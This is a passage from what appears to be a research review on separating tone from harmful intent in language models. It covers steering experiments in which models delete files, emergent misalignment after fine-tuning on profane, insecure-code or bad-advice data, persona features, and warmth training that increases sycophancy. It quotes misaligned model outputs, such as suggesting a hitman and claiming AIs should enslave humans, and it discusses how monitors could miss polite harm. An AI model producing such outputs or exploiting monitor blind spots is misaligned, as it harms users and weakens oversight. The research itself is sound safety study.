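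Sadness had a larger effect, at 52.0% and 62.1%. Fear produced at most 5.7%, so using it as the only control would have made the effect look specific to pain. Three random directions produced 11.9–27.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B deleted the files in 35.6% of trials when steered along a random direction, not far below the 48.0% for pain. As in the "automated grader" experiment, random steering alone changed the rate of misconduct.

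The order of the buttons mattered even more. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B made the harmful choice with the pain direction added.

| Harmful button | Described first | Described second |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the files | 67.3% | 9.4% |
| Deletes the photographs | 92.1% | 15.8% |

Much of the effect was therefore a shift toward whichever option came first. Listing the harmful button first in every trial would have greatly inflated the estimated effect of the pain direction. A study of sabotage should likewise list the harmful option first in half of the trials and report the results for each order separately.

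The effect did become specific to pain when Ferrara changed the alternative, so that the harmful button came with no promise of relief and the other button turned on a desk lamp. Ferrara tested both button orders. Some of the models also carried an adapter, a small set of extra weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop models from denying that they have feelings. The table shows how often each model chose to delete the photographs.

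| Model | Pain direction | Sadness direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 83.4% | 15.8% |

When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the difference disappeared in the 32B model without the adapter (56.2% for pain and 55.9% for sadness). This may be because steering with sadness makes the model more inclined to take any action. When the other switch is dead, deleting the photographs is the only action that has an effect, whereas the lamp gives the model a harmless one. An experiment on intent should therefore offer both a harmless action and the option to do nothing. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a general push toward action for a wish to harm.

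Ferrara mainly asked whether a model can report the pain direction while it is active. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in the main experiment's 2,880 steered trials, although a probe distinguished pain from sadness almost perfectly just before the model answered. After training on examples, the model without the adapter could name the condition correctly on new tasks. The information was therefore available, but the model did not report it without training. Asking an agent about its state may therefore be no more informative than reading the calm prose of a model that cheats.

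## Fine-tuning studies: rude helpful models and courteous harmful ones

Researchers can also fill the four cells by choosing the training data. They can fine-tune one copy of a model on rude but helpful answers and another on courteous but harmful ones, then ask both copies questions unrelated to the training. If tone and intent are separate in the model, the first copy should become ruder but not more harmful, and the second should do the reverse.

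Fine-tuning is less precise than steering because it changes whatever helps the model imitate the data. But fine-tuning studies bear directly on whether a company that screens training data should worry more about profanity or about polite bad advice.

### Wikipedia topics with swearing

Hunter (2025), in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, trained a model on rude but benign answers. Hunter prompted Llama-3.1-8B with "tell me about" followed by topics drawn at random from Wikipedia article titles. Another model then rewrote each answer to include frequent swearing while keeping its facts and helpfulness.

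Some rewrites did more than add swear words. Hunter used two models to check each one for faults such as hostility toward the reader, added speculation, or disparaging remarks about a people or place. Only answers that passed both checks were kept. About 2,000 remained, and Hunter checked a sample of 30 and found them satisfactory. A control copy of Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the original, clean answers.

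Hunter then gave both copies the questions from the first study of emergent misalignment. The profane model swore in these answers too, and it became less coherent. When a user said they were bored, it replied "What kind of shit are you bored with, exactly?" and offered to help if they told it more. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed a global minimum wage and a near-total ban on fossil fuels. When offered a wish, it requested the FBI's file on the Doors in one answer and the name and address of a woman who had left it in another.

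Only the last of these is sinister. Hunter concluded that all the answers suited the kind of person who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones were more like ordinary human nastiness than cartoonish evil.

### A judge that dislikes swearing

The automated scores made the profane model look much worse. In studies of emergent misalignment, another language model usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. In a trial on 200 answers, Hunter's judge gave very low scores to harmless answers that contained swearing, including a 10 for a profane description of the Svalbard seed vault.

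Hunter switched to a different judge and told it that profanity was not misalignment if the message was helpful and harmless. The bias shrank but did not disappear. It was weakest for answers that differed only in profanity and stronger for answers that were also gruff or sassy.

Hunter then read the 75 answers that the new judge had rated worst. Ten were clearly malicious, and two were selfish but not malicious. The other 63 (84%) were neither. The review covered only the lowest-rated answers, so it doesn't give an overall rate of misconduct, but it shows that most of the apparent misalignment among them was a matter of manner.

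If the judge in a study of rude models treats rudeness as harm, training on rude data will seem to cause harm even when it only causes rudeness. Scoring the two separately helps. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misconduct against separate rubrics, with abusive language on one scale and deception and dangerous content on others. They applied it to eight models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates of misconduct could misbehave in very different ways. A model that only swears should score badly for abuse and normally on the rest, provided the judges for the other scales can ignore swearing. Harmless but profane answers would be a good test of whether they can.

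The ten malicious answers still need explaining, because Hunter found none from the control model. Some hostile answers may have survived the filter. Even a sample of 30 with no bad answers is compatible with a rate of nearly one in ten. But that may be too few to have caused the malicious answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o trained on a mix of good and bad data became misaligned only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. A smaller model might be more sensitive.

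Another possibility is that the training changed only how often the model swears, and that answers that begin with swearing are more likely to turn nasty. To test this, Hunter suggests having the original model continue the profane model's answers from the first swear word. If its continuations are as malicious as the profane model's, the training may have changed only word choice.

Hunter favours a third explanation, that the model adopts the character of someone who swears, along with that person's other habits. A researcher could distinguish this from the word-choice explanation by reading an intent probe just before the answer begins. The probe should already detect a change in character at that point, but not an effect of the swear words.

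Other harmless data can have the same effect as profanity. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which training on scatological answers and unusual aesthetic preferences led to emergent misalignment. The cause may therefore be any sharp departure from how an assistant normally talks, such as rudeness.

### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known harmful training data has almost no tone. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation.

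The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers were menacing, such as one declaring that AIs should enslave humans. Others had the tone of a helpful adviser. When a user complained about her husband, the model said that having him killed "could be a fresh start" and suggested she consider a hitman.

A control experiment suggests that intent is the cause. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for the flaws, for example for teaching. This did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did training on secure code. Neither insecure version is rude, but the assistant deceives the user only when the user didn't ask for the flaws. Comparing the two therefore comes close to measuring the effect of intent in a neutral tone.

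The result may not hold in every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B. Copies trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the educational version 4.5–8.0%, so the expected difference was absent or reversed. Nadaf did find that the first training update pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more when the user had not asked for the flaws, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared.

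Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model they had told to be "evil and misaligned". This produced misalignment too, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. A list of numbers can't be rude, but numbers such as 666 and 911 were common in these lists, and their unpleasant associations may have contributed.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues built datasets of harmful answers about medicine, risky investments and extreme sports, written in an ordinary assistant's voice. In one example, the assistant tells a parent whose child has swallowed bleach to give the child vinegar. In another, it cheerfully assures a white-water kayaker that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. After training on these datasets, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 18–39% of the time and incoherent answers less than 1% of the time.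 A version of the model specialised for programming, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent answers 33% of the time.

Courteous harmful data can therefore cause broad misconduct, while the rude benign data seems to have caused only a little. Screening training data by tone would reject Hunter's rude encyclopedia answers and accept the courteous bleach advice. The size of the difference is uncertain because the experiments used different models, judges and amounts of data.

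It is also unclear whether polite harmful data makes a model ruder, because the bad-advice studies scored answers for harm and coherence but not courtesy. A double dissociation requires both results, and rating the existing answers for rudeness would be an easy way to get the missing one.

### Six steering vectors

In a later draft, Hunter asked whether rude and harmful training data change a model in the same way internally, and compared six fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Turner's group had trained three of them, on medical, financial and sports advice. The fourth was another researcher's independent replication of the medical model. Hunter had trained the other two, one on profane answers and one on "malicious" data.

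For each copy, Hunter computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and neutral prompts, chose the layer where steering worked best, and scaled the vector to length 1. The table gives the reported cosine similarities.

| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Medical and repeated medical | 0.853 |
| Financial and sports | 0.746 |
| Profane and malicious | 0.412 |
| Malicious and medical | −0.081 |
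| Malicious and repeated medical | −0.131 |
| Profane and repeated medical | −0.209 |
| Profane and medical | −0.235 |

Hunter found an angle of 100.2° between the average of the two medical vectors and the average of the profane and malicious vectors. Only 5.6% of the medical vector's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the profane and malicious vectors. Hunter concluded that misalignment has several independent mechanisms, including harmful advice and an aggressive persona.

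If this is right, a monitor built from a rude model could miss a polite harmful one entirely. But "independent" is too strong even on these figures, because a similarity of −0.235 is far outside the range expected for random directions. The two vectors are partly opposed, so courteous bad advice would lower the monitor's alarm score rather than leave it unchanged.

The extraction method is a larger concern. Harmful and neutral prompts differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in the user's intent, so each vector reflects how one model responds to all those differences. A profane model may swear at a harmful request while a medical model answers it calmly, and their vectors would then differ partly in tone. The similarities are also oddly low, since the six copies share a base model and a contrast between harmful and neutral prompts should pick up much of the same content in each. The chosen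 layers varied slightly, which may have lowered them. Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on identical prompts would measure more directly what the training changed.

The groups also partly match the teams that trained the models. Hunter trained both the profane and the malicious model, so their similarity of 0.412 could reflect a shared training procedure. The two medical vectors match closely, which shows that different teams can get the same result, but nobody replicated the profane model. Each vector comes from a single training run, and six vectors from one base model are too few to separate the effects of data, tone and team.

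The draft is also inconsistent. In the introduction, Hunter attributes 60–80% of the similarity structure to a dominant shared component, but later concludes that there is no shared core. The steering results also fit that conclusion poorly. Hunter's two vectors were 57–64% as effective on the advice models as on their own models, while the advice vectors were only 12–15% as effective on Hunter's models. If the mechanisms were independent, neither set of vectors should have had much effect on the other's models.

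The judge may explain part of that asymmetry. Hunter scored these experiments with the pipeline from the profanity study. If the profane vector made an advice model swear, the judge would probably have lowered its alignment scores whether or not its advice got worse. Rescoring a sample by hand would show how much of the transfer was real.

### Do the bad-advice models share a tone?

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports much more agreement between harmful fine-tunes. It found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but this requires an extra penalty during training. The general solution fits the data better and is more robust to perturbations than the narrow one.

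Nadaf compared versions of Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found that training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The three scored 0.90 on an index of how much of the shift they shared, compared with 0.11 for similar random changes. Hunter's draft, by contrast, puts the medical vectors in a different group from the financial and sports ones, with a typical similarity of less than about 0.2 between groups. The advice was polite and covered the same three subjects in both comparisons, so tone can't explain why they disagree. The disagreement probably comes from the different base models or extraction methods.

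Two further studies looked for shared components instead of shared directions. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a small set of parameters that contributed to emergent misalignment in one field and set them to zero before fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment in that field and usually in the others, although the models still learned the bad advice. Removing random parameters, or those that help a model comply with harmful requests, did not have this effect.

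*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to misalignment in three harmful fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B. Three of the top five head locations were the same in every model. This overlap is weaker evidence of shared intent than it would otherwise be, because Izawa and colleagues found heads that contribute to every persona, including humorous and passionate ones.

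Shared tone could explain some of this convergence. The bad-advice datasets follow one format, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. Courtesy itself is an unlikely cause, because the original models were already courteous and the training was unlikely to change that. Wang and colleagues also found that correct advice in the same fields caused no misalignment. But good advice tends to include warnings that bad advice leaves out, so the harmful datasets may share a breezy, reassuring tone that the correct ones lack.

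Nadaf tested for style more directly, using the original model before any harmful training. The test ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancelled out the effect of the response's wording. Nadaf repeated this in four fields and found a small set of directions, called a persona subspace, that the fields shared. Contrasts in style, such as formal against casual, gave a second subspace for comparison.

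The overlap between the persona and style subspaces was 0.182, on a scale where 1 means they coincide, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. But the overlap expected by chance is only about 0.0016, so the two are clearly related. Tone seems to be a minor part of what the harmful fine-tunes share, at least if the style contrasts cover the relevant kinds of tone. A contrast between formal and casual speech, for example, might miss both menace and breezy reassurance.

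The persona subspace also affects behavior. Training on bad advice led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of the activations throughout training, the rate fell to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size only lowered it to 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These interventions used the whole subspace, including the part that overlaps with style, so they don't show which part mattered. Removing the subspace stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all. Because the prompts contrasted recklessness with caution, the subspace may have little to do with malice.

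Response length is another surface feature that can mislead researchers in the same way. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in length between examples of good and bad behavior mostly explained why a misaligned model seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples. When the lengths matched, the rapid recovery disappeared.

The missing experiment is to write rude versions of both the good and the bad advice, train a copy of the same model on each of the four datasets, and measure how far each copy's activations shift from the original model's. The formulas for *I*, *T* and *X* would then apply to these shifts. If rude and courteous bad advice shift activations in the same direction, relative to good advice in the same tone, shared courtesy can't explain the convergence.

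### Toxic, sarcastic and understated personas

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse-autoencoder features to find what changes in GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. They picked 1,000 features that became more active after training on bad advice, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment without ruining the text.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", responds most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Three others concern sarcasm, and two more are labeled "understatement" and "scathing review". Most of these labels describe a way of talking, yet the features became more active in models trained on code and advice that contained no toxic speech. The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the tests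 detected any misconduct.

This could mean that GPT-4o represents harmful intent and hostile tone together. Steering the model with the toxic persona feature made it talk like a comically evil character, which fits that reading. But ill-intentioned characters on the web and in fiction usually talk like villains, so a feature for ill intent could easily get a label about toxic speech. Running the autoencoder on Hunter's profane encyclopedia answers and on some polite sabotage would help decide between the two readings.

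The features also cause different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. A single direction for misalignment would therefore hide important differences between them.

Wang and colleagues came close to varying the manner of harmful data by writing two sets of wrong answers for each field, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones included more technical detail. Training on obvious errors tended to activate two of the sarcasm features, and training on subtle errors the understatement feature. The models trained on subtle errors were also less likely to recommend illegal acts or give absurd answers.

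How harmful training data is written may influence which kind of misconduct follows. Comparing obvious with subtle harmful advice doesn't isolate tone, though, because the two also differ in how wrong they are.

Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment overall, but this may be because models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the judge classed as incoherent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the opposite with a cruder medical dataset. Training on advice to eat a rusty nail caused considerably more misalignment than training on mistaken advice to take iron supplements.

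Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, but also for deception and manipulation, which describe conduct more than tone. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features that drove misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Menacing speech and harmful aims usually appear together in such stories, so a model trained on them sees few examples that would help it learn the two separately.

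Harmful training also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the feature whose activity fell most in misaligned models represents the ordinary assistant persona. Strengthening that feature brought the models' misalignment score below 1%. On this view, a misaligned model has partly lost its usual character and may not have gained any malice.

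This would explain why fine-tuning on either profane answers or polite bad advice can lead to some malicious answers, since both depart from the ordinary assistant. But the ordinary assistant is both courteous and benign, so a feature for it confounds tone with intent, as the evil vector does. The feature's activity could fall because a model has become rude, harmful, or both.

### Training models to be warm

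A change of tone can also make a model less reliable even when nothing in the training is hostile. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They compared 50 rewrites with the originals and then fine-tuned five models on the warm versions.

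Warmth training raised the models' error rates by 7.43 percentage points on average, across tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, disinformation and medicine. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

The cold control shows that fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' higher error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same responses in a direct, concise and neutral style and trained three of the models on them. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Response length doesn't explain the increase either. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but their error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length.

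Fine-tuning meant to change only the models' tone also changed their conduct. The warm models' errors resemble those of someone who avoids contradicting a friend. They don't look like malice, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and mostly did as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

The change was also not purely one of tone, because Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, and a reply that validates a false belief is already partly wrong. They acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may differ in other ways too. Validating a false belief is harder to combine with a correction than complimenting the user is. This may be why their result differs from the steering experiments on sycophancy, in which praise had little effect on false agreement in the Qwen models. The cold style was not rude, so the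 control doesn't show how hostility would affect accuracy.

Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training makes models more susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This is compatible with the unchanged refusal rates, because a model can refuse a plain harmful request and still comply with a disguised one.

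Cheung and Yang ask whether warmth itself makes a model compliant or whether the way researchers build the training data does. Friendly replies usually go to friendly users, so a model may learn warmth and compliance together. Cheung and Yang therefore rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm replies that calm the situation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Both proposals add warm replies that do not give in, which ordinary chat data mostly lacks.
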